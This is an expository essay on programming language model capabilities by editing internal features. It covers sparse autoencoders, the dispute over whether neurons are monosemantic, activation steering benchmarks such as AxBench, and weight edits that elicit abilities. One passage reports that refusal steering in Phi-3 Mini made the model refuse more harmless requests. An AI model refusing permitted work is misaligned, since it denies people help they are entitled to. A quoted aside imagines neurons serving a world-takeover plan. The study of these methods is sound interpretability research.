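# Feature-level programming of language model capabilities: prospects and risks

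## Features, capabilities and what it would mean to program them

Feature-level programming means changing what a language model can do by editing identified parts of its internals, rather than by writing a better prompt or training the model on more examples. The idea comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent. A researcher who can identify the part of a network that handles Portuguese, flattery, or long division could in principle strengthen that part, remove it, or add a new part beside it. How well this works is an open question, and much of the disagreement stems from a more basic disagreement about what the parts are.

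### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model consists almost entirely of weights, which are numbers learned in training that then stay the same for every user and every question. A large model has billions of them. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights while processing an input. They differ from token to token and disappear when the computation ends. An edit to activations therefore lasts only while someone keeps applying it, whereas an edit to weights remains until someone undoes it.

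Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector of several thousand numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds something back to it. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another. The other kind of layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and contains the neurons. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives the formula for the gated version:

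MLP(h) = W_down ( σ(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h )

Here h is the incoming vector, the three W's are weight matrices, σ is a smooth threshold function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each neuron corresponds to one index i. The layer takes two weighted sums of h, using row i of W_gate and row i of W_up, applies σ to the first, and multiplies the results. This gives a single number, the neuron's activation. The layer then adds column i of W_down, scaled by the activation, to the residual stream. A neuron therefore has fixed weights (two vectors for reading, one for writing) and a changing activation, and an editor can modify either. The activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs may occur on quite different text. Researchers call each sign a pole of the neuron.

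### Concepts as directions

Any list of numbers, such as a network's activations, is also a point in a space with that many dimensions. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a toy network of three neurons. A researcher has the network process text about cats in various contexts, averages the activations, and gets something like (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from zero to that point is a candidate "cat direction", and when later activations lie close to it, the model is probably dealing with cats. Directions can also be added and subtracted. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) gives the example of taking the vector for Paris, subtracting France and adding Italy to get Rome.

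A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a model represents internally. Researchers usually model it as a direction in the activations, a view that combines two separate assumptions set out in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent many of the variables they compute with as directions. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network can hold more such directions than its space has dimensions. This is possible because the directions need not be exactly perpendicular, and a space of several thousand dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular ones. Whether people can understand the features is a separate question, raised in the discussion below the essay. A network might represent everything in a form that is interpretable but more complicated than directions, or it might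 use directions throughout that nobody can understand.

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, builds both assumptions into a tool. It is an auxiliary network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, write the reconstruction this way:

ĥ = b + Σ z_f d_f

The activation is roughly a constant bias b plus the sum, over all features f, of each feature's strength z_f times its direction d_f. Almost all the strengths are zero on any given token. The dictionary that Tan and colleagues used has 131,072 features for one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with about nine billion weights.

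A made-up case with three numbers instead of thousands shows the mechanics. Let the bias be (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and let the dictionary hold four features, one more than the space has dimensions. Portuguese text has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), tax filing has (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the other two are cats and drug dosage. On a token from a Portuguese tax form the SAE gives Portuguese a strength of 2, tax filing a strength of 0.5, and the other two zero. Then:

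(0.1, 0.1, 0.1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 2.0, 0.5)

If the true activation was (1.4, 2.0, 0.3), the reconstruction misses by (0.1, 0, −0.2). This error is easy to overlook and can matter a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with the output of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model's predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. His estimate was extrapolated from scaling curves and concerns the SAEs of 2024, but it is a reason not to treat a list of features as the whole content of an activation.

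Features are also named after training. Training produces directions and strengths, and then someone, now usually another language model, reads the text on which a feature fires and writes a label. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists one from Qwen3-32B (an Alibaba model whose weights anyone can download) with three automatic labels. One is "the impact, the most, the risks". Another describes common function words, especially "the" and forms of "to be", and the third describes words that tend to begin sentences. An engineer who turned that feature up based on any one label would be guessing at the effect.

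### Which unit to edit

An editor can choose among at least four kinds of unit. Neurons are already part of the network, so finding them requires no extra training and they leave no reconstruction error. SAE features require a second training run and do leave reconstruction error, but they can pick out concepts that several neurons share. A third option is to run the model on text with a property and on text without it, average the activations for each, and subtract one average from the other. This takes little compute and gives exactly one direction, for the concept the researcher had in mind. But as Astral Codex Ten notes of the cat direction, the result is only as good as the contexts used to produce it, and the model may hold several cat concepts (biology, pets, metaphor) in several places. The fourth kind is the parameter component, a simple piece of a weight matrix, which researchers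 obtain by splitting the matrix into parts that they can study and edit separately.

Researchers have disputed for years which of these is natural, in the sense that the network itself computes with it, and the dispute became public in October 2026. Early on, they hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, but they kept finding neurons that fired for several apparently unrelated things, a trait they named polysemanticity. A famous example in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, fired for both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Superposition was proposed as an explanation. Under this account, a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts that rarely occur together. Early measurements found few interpretable neurons. In a 2023 Anthropic study, the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability,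 and an OpenAI project of the same year could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Researchers therefore trained second networks, called SAEs, to separate the overlapping concepts, but these also disappointed. According to Astral Codex Ten, by 2024–2025 different teams mapping the same model reported different results, and a feature that had seemed to mean "God" also fired on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring passage.

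Nick Cammarata started the OpenAI project and co-wrote the 2020 paper that presented the cat-and-car neuron. He is now at the American interpretability company Goodfire, and on 15 October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and the field had misread the evidence. On his new reading, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also activate it, and round shapes reduce its activation. According to *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a summary by the aggregator Head Topics, a revision of 30 October clarifies that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

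For language models, he reports "preliminary audits" of Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. Nobody yet understands the other 2–4%. The offshoots come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts to detect related things as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

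Cammarata calls the whole essay a working hypothesis. He says in a footnote that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts, the depth of the layer, and what one views as a single thing, and that he kept a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one. The rise from 1.7% to 90% is also not a like-for-like comparison, because the older figure is for GPT-2 XL, a much earlier model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have just one main meaning. The statistical error for a sample of that size is only about four percentage points either way. Deciding what counts as one meaning is a much larger source of doubt, because a sufficiently abstract description can cover almost any collection of things. A description becomes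 credible when it correctly predicts new cases, as "V shape" does with pool tables.

Researchers' reactions to the essay ranged from enthusiastic to unimpressed. An anonymous OpenAI employee thought it might be a major moment in scientific history. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, and thought that it defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely. He also doubts that legible neurons would guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could serve a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford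 called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, since one can know what most neurons respond to and still barely understand how they work together.

Measurements by other groups support part of the case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so explaining a behaviour need not take more neurons than features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate an MLP layer with a sparse set of features, and finds that many of their features are essentially single neurons. For the features it matched to a neuron, the neuron's activation alone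 predicted when the feature would fire with a median score of at least 0.977, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score shows that the matches are good, but it isn't evidence against the features that had no match.

On the other side, *DUNE* (2026) shows three neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, that do look mixed. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to chemistry, biology and software. Three chosen examples cannot establish how common mixed neurons are, and Cammarata would expect coarser neurons in a model this small. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the first post by a pseudonymous group on the forum LessWrong, is a more systematic reply. It builds on the essay's technical companion, in which Curt Tigges and coauthors kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the selected sub-networks of one Qwen model and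 saw its prediction error rise by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai applied the same error budget to 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model must keep fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold, from some 14,000 per token to 286,000, which leaves more neurons to interpret in larger models. The study measures how many neurons matter, not how many have one meaning, and the group had yet to report its direct test of the 90% claim when it posted in late November.

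Neurons seem to be a serious candidate again for the unit of editing, though no unit has been shown to be best. Even if Cammarata is right, neurons would not give an editor single-purpose switches. Silencing the "iy" neuron also affects how the model handles "do it yourself". Such damage is easier to foresee when a neuron's meanings are related than when they are packed together arbitrarily, but it still happens.

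### Capability, disposition and knowledge

When an edit makes a model do something new, it may have changed the model's capabilities, dispositions or knowledge. A capability is what a model can do under the best available conditions, with a good prompt, enough room to work and the tools the task requires. A disposition is what it tends to do by default, such as refusing, flattering or answering briefly. Knowledge is the specific information stored in the weights, such as the capital of a country or the usual dose of a drug. A model can have knowledge without the related capability, as when it recites the rules of chess but plays badly. It can also have both and still decline to answer. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability that its weights already support.

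The boundary between capabilities and dispositions is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Suppose a model has a limit of 4,000 tokens to solve a mathematics problem. Its method is sound but wordy and needs 6,000, so every attempt is cut off before the answer and scores zero. An engineer turns up a feature for conciseness, the solution shrinks to 3,000 tokens, and the model passes. The unedited model would also have passed with a limit of 8,000, so it already had the capability, and the edit changed a disposition, wordiness, although the higher score looks like a new ability. But this conclusion depends on what counts as the "best available conditions". If the hardware cannot go beyond 4,000 tokens, the unedited model cannot succeed under any available condition, and by the same definition the edit did add a capability. Anyone claiming that an edit created an ability should therefore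 state how many tokens, attempts and tools the unedited model had, and should have tested it with plenty of each.

### From "neuron programming" to five requirements

Goodfire offered the first commercial version of this idea. In *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, published on 20 November 2024, Eric Ho promised engineers an "expressive programming language of neurons" and declared that neuron programming was the future. The units were SAE features rather than neurons, and the method was steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. Ho argued that a prompt is a roundabout attempt to activate certain features, so an engineer might as well set them directly. His examples included a slider for conciseness, separate styles for ten customer segments, a service agent that offers bigger discounts when it detects an angry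 customer, and "Conscious Llama", a model steered to engage deeply with questions about consciousness.

All of these are dispositions. The post's only measurement, a chart of average response length at different steering strengths, also concerns a disposition. Ho said that a developer who wants to give a model new knowledge should fine-tune it, meaning train it further on chosen examples, because steering "doesn't introduce external information". He did not say whether steering can introduce new skills.

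Programming a model through its features requires more than adjusting their strength. At a minimum, it seems, an engineer must be able to find the unit responsible for a behaviour, change it, predict the result, combine several changes, and make them last.

Finding the right unit takes more than searching a list of labels, because a unit that is active alongside a behaviour need not produce it. When Tan and colleagues had AI agents search for features matching 20 concepts, the best agents' features came close to the experts' choices at distinguishing relevant text from irrelevant text, but moved the model's own writing only a little more than half as strongly. Changing one unit without affecting its neighbours is also difficult, because their directions can overlap. In the made-up dictionary above, the directions for Portuguese and tax filing overlap, so adding one unit of Portuguese also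 raises the reading along the tax direction by 0.48. Real spaces have thousands of dimensions and most overlaps are far smaller, but the dictionaries are also far larger.

Programming a model, as opposed to changing it by trial and error, requires predicting what an edit will do. An engineer who has to run the edited model on everything to find out is still working largely by trial and error. Prediction matters more when edits are combined, because two edits that behave well alone may interfere with each other. Any ambitious use will need many edits at once, and even Conscious Llama required several features.

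Steering does worst on the last requirement. It doesn't change the weights, so the model reverts as soon as somebody stops adding the vector, and an engineer who steers through a vendor's service depends on the vendor to keep it running. In February 2026 Goodfire placed a notice above Ho's post saying that it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and the API that let other software use the features. The notice gave no reason. Neuronpedia continued to list one of Goodfire's dictionaries, the SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. By then Goodfire's stated ambition had shifted from a language for editing finished models to what its *on optimism for interpretability* calls "intentionally designed systems". In the same month as the notice, the company set out a programme of intentional design, which means using interpretability tools to select what a model learns during training.

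## Turning features up or down while the model runs

Researchers kept studying steering after Goodfire deprecated its steering product, partly because steering is the easiest feature edit to try: it can take as little as one vector addition per token. It is harder to tell whether steering controls a model better than a plain written instruction does. Since January 2025, much of that debate has concerned AxBench, a benchmark on which steering with SAE features did badly.

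### One edit, step by step

An engineer who wants a model to drift into Portuguese first has to choose which layer to edit. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) chose a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time, because they expected to find abstract features there. They trained their SAEs on the residual stream because it is smaller than an MLP layer, so the SAEs take less compute to train and run. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features, but about 65% of them never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

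Next the engineer needs a feature. The obvious way to find one is to search the labels for "Portuguese", and much of the dispute over steering is about whether that is good enough. With d for the feature's direction and h for the residual stream at the chosen layer, the simplest edit is:

h ← h + αd

The number α is the strength. In the made-up model with three numbers per activation, the Portuguese direction was (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a token from a Portuguese tax form had the activation (1.4, 2.0, 0.3). With α = 5 the edit gives:

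(1.4, 2.0, 0.3) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.4, 6.0, 0.3)

The alternative is clamping, which sets the feature to a fixed value c whatever its strength was before. The engineer runs the SAE on the activation, replaces the feature's strength z with c, and rebuilds the activation from the dictionary. The usual practice is to work out the reconstruction error beforehand and add it back afterwards. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from September 2024, explains the reason: whatever the SAE failed to capture then passes through unaltered. Everything except the one feature cancels out, which leaves:

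h ← h + (c − z)d

The SAE measured a Portuguese strength of 2 on the tax-form token, so clamping to 5 adds only 3 units of the direction and gives (3.2, 4.4, 0.3). On an English token, where the strength is 0, the same clamp adds all 5 units. Clamping to 0 switches the feature off, which on the tax-form token subtracts 2 units and gives (0.2, 0.4, 0.3). Clamping thus brings every token to the same level instead of moving every token by the same amount, as adding does. It also takes more compute, because the SAE has to read the activation at each token to determine how much to add.

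The strength is the hardest thing to set. Researchers often express it as a multiple of the highest value the feature reached on ordinary text. If the Portuguese feature peaked at 8, a factor of 0.5 means a strength of 4, and a factor of 10 means 80, far outside the range the later layers received in training. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's best-known demonstration on an open model, found that the best strength was about half the size of the layer's typical activation. Only a narrow range of strengths worked, and one that suited one prompt often failed on another. In that project, clamping the feature made the concept appear more often than adding to it did, and the text stayed fluent.

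The remaining layers then run as usual on the altered vector, and the engineer's code repeats the edit at each new token. No single edit has to produce the whole effect, because after a few words of Portuguese, the text itself makes more Portuguese likely.

### Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic's early demonstrations clamped features at strengths that now look extreme. *Scaling Monosemanticity* clamped a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a transit infrastructure feature to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have.

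The experiments on computer code are more informative because code has right answers. One feature fires on functions that add numbers. The team showed the model a function that multiplies its two inputs and asked for the output on 1 and 2. The unedited model answered 2. With the addition feature set to five times its maximum activation, the model answered 3 and wrote that the function returns the sum of its inputs. Another feature fires on many kinds of programming error, from misspelt variable names to division by zero. Setting it to three times its maximum made the model produce a false error message for correct code. Setting it to minus five times its maximum made the model predict what buggy code would have printed without the bug. When the team also added one more input marker to the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the function with the bug fixed.

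These results show that changing some features changes what the model computes, so those features don't just accompany a concept. The results don't show how many features have this effect. The team picked features that were easy to interpret, and it describes the bug-fixing result as sensitive to the details of the prompt.

On 23 May 2024 Anthropic put the bridge version online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), if asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and if asked for a love story, it would write about a car longing to cross its beloved bridge in the fog. The company stressed that it had used neither a hidden instruction nor fine-tuning, and called the edit "a precise, surgical change". The effect was less precise, since the bridge came up in answers to most questions, relevant or not. This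 hardly matters for a demonstration, but an engineer who wants to change one behaviour without disrupting the others needs a much gentler setting and needs to know that such a setting exists.

### The social-bias study

Five months later, Anthropic looked for that setting in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), varying the strength of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology in the same model from −20 to 20. At each of nine strengths, the researchers gave the model MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, to measure its general ability. Accuracy held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell steeply outside that range. A second test, on medical research questions, gave similar results. The researchers were surprised that one range suited every feature they tested, but it may not suit others, since the model has millions.

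Steering within the safe range could reduce bias on BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about age, disability, gender and six other characteristics. Turning a feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" up from 0 to 5 lowered the overall bias score by only about 3%, but it lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy. Steering with a "Neutrality and Impartiality" feature reduced bias in all nine categories, possibly with a slight loss of accuracy.

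The model's political opinions changed much more. As the strength of a feature for anti-abortion views rose from −5 to 5, the model chose anti-abortion answers 50% more often, while a feature for left-wing ideology reduced them by 47%. Some features also had effects that their labels didn't suggest. For example, a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the score for age bias.

The measurements are rough because the researchers estimated each probability from ten sampled answers. All the tests were multiple-choice, so they provide little evidence of how a steered model writes. The code steered the user's question as well as the answer, so the edit may have changed how the model read the question. The most awkward finding for advocates of steering is that ordinary prompts shifted the model's answers about as strongly and selectively as steering did in preliminary experiments on abortion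 and immigration. These experiments appear among the post's suggestions for future work.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this comparison at scale. It drew concept descriptions from Neuronpedia's labels for Google's public SAEs, 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-9B and two in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, the model had to answer ordinary instructions, such as a request for advice or an explanation, while working the concept into the answer.

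For the prompting method, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. For fine-tuning, another model wrote 72 example answers containing the concept, and the researchers trained on those. One version, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. Another, LoReFT, trains a small correction to the activations. Each steering method used a single direction, such as the SAE feature with the matching label or the difference between average activations with and without the concept. The researchers also introduced ReFT-r1, which uses the examples to train a direction to both detect and produce the concept.

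They tried 14 strengths for each steering direction on each concept, using five instructions to pick the best and five others to measure the result. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, generated the data, and a language model acted as judge. It gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

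score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any mark is zero, the whole answer scores zero. This happens to a fluent essay about the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to a question about tax, and to a perfect answer about tax that never mentions the bridge.

Averaged over the four places, prompting scored 0.894, LoReFT 0.741 and LoRA 0.615. ReFT-r1 was the only steering method that came close, with 0.543. Steering with the difference of averages scored 0.239, and steering with SAE features scored 0.165. In concept-by-concept comparisons, prompting beat SAE steering 94.5% of the time. The gap was also wider on the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07, up from about 0.7 on the smaller one, while SAE steering barely changed. Larger models follow instructions better, which doesn't obviously help steering. Both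 Gemma models date from 2024, so the gap may well be larger on current models, though AxBench's results can't confirm this.

With every method, answers followed the instruction less and less well as Wu and colleagues increased the steering strength. When they steered later layers, the concept kept getting stronger in the answers, but when they steered earlier layers, it peaked and then faded as the text became incoherent.

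One objection to the design is that it penalizes SAEs for wrong labels. The concepts were the SAE's own feature labels. If a label is wrong, steering with that feature fails however well the feature works, because the judge scores the output for a concept the feature never represented. Prompting and fine-tuning avoid this problem because they work from the label itself. Wu and colleagues accept that shallow labels explain at least some of the SAEs' poor results. They also tried ignoring the labels and picking whichever feature best separated example texts with the concept from those without it, but this scored 0.157, slightly worse than before. As with the features that Tan and colleagues' agents chose, the features that detected a concept well did not steer well.

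### Choosing features by what they do

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied by distinguishing input features, which mainly respond to what the model has just read, from output features, which mainly influence what it writes next. A feature is rarely both. They found mostly input features in the first half of Gemma's layers and mostly output features in the last third.

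To tell them apart, the researchers first multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. This gives the 20 tokens that the feature would favour if it acted directly on the output. They then run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the feature turned up strongly, and look at whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. The feature's output score is essentially the rise in this quantity:

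(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

If a token ranks first with a probability of 0.8, the score is close to 0.8. A token ranked halfway down a vocabulary of 100,000, with a probability of one in a million, scores close to zero. The test takes one pass through the model and needs no examples of the concept.

Two features illustrate what the output score measures. One fires reliably on the word "primary" and has an output score of 0.000005. At moderate strength it had little effect, and at high strength it made the model write "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". The other favours words for hair and has an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength it led the model to write a normal sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

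When Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores, the favoured tokens appeared about twice as often in the steered text. This increase partly follows from the method, since they measured success by counting the same 20 tokens used to compute the score. Their rerun of AxBench on Gemma-2-9B is better evidence because its judge checks for the concept rather than particular tokens.

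| Method on Gemma-2-9B (scale 0–2) | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (Wu and colleagues) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE features (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

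The scores roughly tripled, but the filter accounts for only part of that. It accounts for most of the gain at layer 20, but at layer 31 the rerun without a filter raised the SAE steering score from 0.140 to 0.387, three quarters of the total gain. Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have sampled different instructions, or that the judge may be unstable. A difference of 0.25 between two runs of nominally the same experiment is a reason to be cautious about relying on any single AxBench score.

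The filtered average also covers only concepts whose feature passed the test, whereas the original average and the scores for prompting cover every concept on the list. Even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features in the researchers' broader sample. The higher average doesn't help an engineer who wants a concept whose feature failed. The reply does show that good steering features exist and that a test that takes little compute finds many of them beforehand.

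Goodfire had used a similar idea in its 2024 work on Llama 3. Its tool uses gradients to estimate how much each active feature contributed to the chosen tokens in the model's latest response, then offers the user the features with the largest total contributions. This finds features that matter in a particular conversation, whereas the output score is computed once per feature, on a neutral sentence.

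### Better labels

In the second reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic feature descriptions with tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. They recorded how often each feature fired on each post and matched a feature to a tag, such as "baseball", when its firing best predicted which posts had that tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs per forum. Then they ran the AxBench test on two layers of Gemma-2-9B with 20 instructions per pair, clamping each feature at 20 strengths to find the best one.

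In several settings, the steered model scored about as high as the LoRA figure from AxBench. This was also true at layer 17, which Jørgensen and Hansen had held out while tuning the method. Prompting still scored higher, as they acknowledge, although the paper's subtitle includes the claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". Steering nearly matched prompting on the judge's score for including the concept, so most of the remaining gap came from damage to fluency or instruction following.

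The comparison with LoRA is indirect. The LoRA score comes from Wu and colleagues' concepts, many of them obscure, while the new SAE scores come from popular topics that a feature matched well. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on the new topics, but not LoRA. Prompting improved, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe choosing a separate strength for each feature as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report choosing a strength for each concept too.

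Removing the output score from the pipeline made only a modest difference. Features that matched a human tag well still tended to steer well, which is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' claim that a feature's activations are a poor guide to its power to steer. The results may differ because Arad and colleagues compared single tokens, such as "primary", whereas a tag describes what a whole post is about. A feature that stays active throughout posts on baseball may be closer to what a model uses when it writes about baseball. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

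Selecting several features instead of one can also improve steering, because a large dictionary often splits a concept among several narrower features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several tasks and steering methods, that taking the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best choice. Features whose directions lay close to that of a trained probe, a small classifier for the behaviour, steered about equally well. A ranking that keeps only one of a concept's features therefore leaves useful ones unused.

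### What steering offers that a prompt does not

A method that performs worse than prompting on average can still be useful if it does things prompting can't. The clearest example is adjusting strength continuously. A prompt can ask for "slightly" or "very" formal writing, but the result depends on how the model interprets those words. With steering, a developer can raise the strength from 2.0 to 2.1, and within a safe range the response often changes gradually, as it did on the political questions in Anthropic's study.

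Steering also adds no text to the context, so it leaves more room for documents and conversation, and the model has no instruction to overlook. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, argue that this matters most for small open models, which often follow style instructions unreliably when the prompt is long. The usual remedy is to add worked examples to the prompt, which uses memory and computing time on every request.

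Turning a feature down is harder in practice than turning it up, although steering should in principle be good at suppression because, unlike an instruction not to mention something, it doesn't put that thing into the prompt. Goodfire found that its SAE often contained "echoes", several features that fired on similar text. Raising one was usually enough to bring out a behaviour, but stopping the behaviour frequently meant lowering several. Goodfire suspects that later layers compensate for a missing feature, much as they would amplify an added one. Other features that looked just as promising had little effect in either direction, perhaps because the model computes part of the concept in layers after the edit.

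Steering requires access to the model's activations, so a developer who reaches a model only through a company's chat service can prompt it but can't steer it. Developers who do have access must set a strength for each feature and check what else changed. Jørgensen and Hansen, who set out to defend SAEs, call steering an exercise in "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label describes what the feature does.

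In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) clamped features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to make it refuse harmful requests. The edited model also refused more harmless requests and scored lower on factual recall and reasoning.

Some of this may come from editing the residual stream. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas instead edit the attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens each token draws information from. Changing a query alters what information the model retrieves without overwriting what it has already computed. They train a separate SAE for each attention head, average the sparse features over examples of the wanted behaviour, and then move the model's features towards that average in small steps rather than adding a fixed vector. With edits of equal strength at layer 17, the disturbance in later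 layers was ten to a hundred times smaller than with residual-stream steering, for a comparable success rate.

### Where steering competes

The best evidence for steering at present comes from multiple-choice tests of social bias. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues used part of the BBQ questions to compute eight directions, one for each kind of bias. After tuning, these improved results by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second benchmark and 1% on a third, and beat prompting in every case. The directions came from labelled data, not from an SAE dictionary, so the results support steering more than they support the use of features. The smaller gains on the other two benchmarks also suggest that much of the benefit is specific to the kind of question used for tuning. *DSO*, from researchers at Apple, reports that current steering methods struggle when the goal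 is equal outcomes across groups, for instance when a model that interprets images should recognise women as doctors as readily as men.

Steering the queries has also done well on narrow tasks with a clear target. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas steered three open models as they planned routes through a grid described in text, where a program can check whether a route is valid and whether it is short, long or away from walls. They also steered the intellectual level of feedback to students and the truthfulness of answers to trick questions. Their method matched or beat prompting on all these tasks, but prompting was a weak baseline on the grid. With worked examples in the prompt, the Qwen model found a suitable safe route only 3.7% of the time.

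Prompting still works better than steering for open-ended writing. SAE steering can now put a popular topic into an answer about as well as a modest fine-tune, if someone has checked the feature and tuned its strength, but it disturbs the rest of the answer more than a prompt does. Steering is competitive with prompting when it shifts a tendency the model already has, such as which of several opinions it selects or how cautious a route it plans, and when the developer can measure the result well enough to find the right strength.

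## Adding an ability or releasing one the model already has

Whether an edit can give a model an ability it lacked is a separate question. In November 2026 a group at MIT reported an edit that seemed to do this. It changed about one in six thousand of a small model's weights and raised the model's score on competition mathematics from 7.9% to 48.1%. Other researchers soon repeated the experiment, compared the edit with simpler changes and examined its parts, which makes it the best-documented case for judging whether an edit added an ability or released one the model already had.

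### Three tests

Releasing an ability means eliciting it, usually by removing an obstacle. An edit adds an ability only if no prompt, setting or number of attempts would have brought that ability out of the unedited model. Comparing scores before and after the edit isn't enough to tell the two apart. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, had frontier models edit Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion weights, so that it would carry out simple word and number tasks (giving antonyms, naming capitals, adding 7) without instructions or examples. The unedited model averaged 0.3%, usually because it copied the input. With the finished edits by Claude Opus 5.5, one of the editors, it averaged 90.4%. But the unedited model scored 89.3% when its prompt included sixteen worked examples, which suggests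 that the edits released an ability it already had.

So one test is to try hard to get the ability out of the unedited model, with better prompts, more attempts and other decoding settings, which are the rules for picking each token from the model's scores. Attempts need some care. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

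A guess on a four-option question has a 25% chance of being right, so ten guesses will include a correct answer 94% of the time. A success among many attempts is therefore evidence of ability only if the model does clearly better than guessing would. Failure is even weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because nobody can try every prompt.

Another test is whether the edit holds enough information to specify the skill. An edit of 1,023 weights, at 16 bits each, holds about two kilobytes. That could fit a short program for long division, but hardly all of school mathematics. Size sets only an upper limit on what an edit can add, since even a huge edit may just activate an ability the model already has. An edit's form can limit it more than its size does. For example, an edit that does the same thing to every token can't encode the steps of a calculation.

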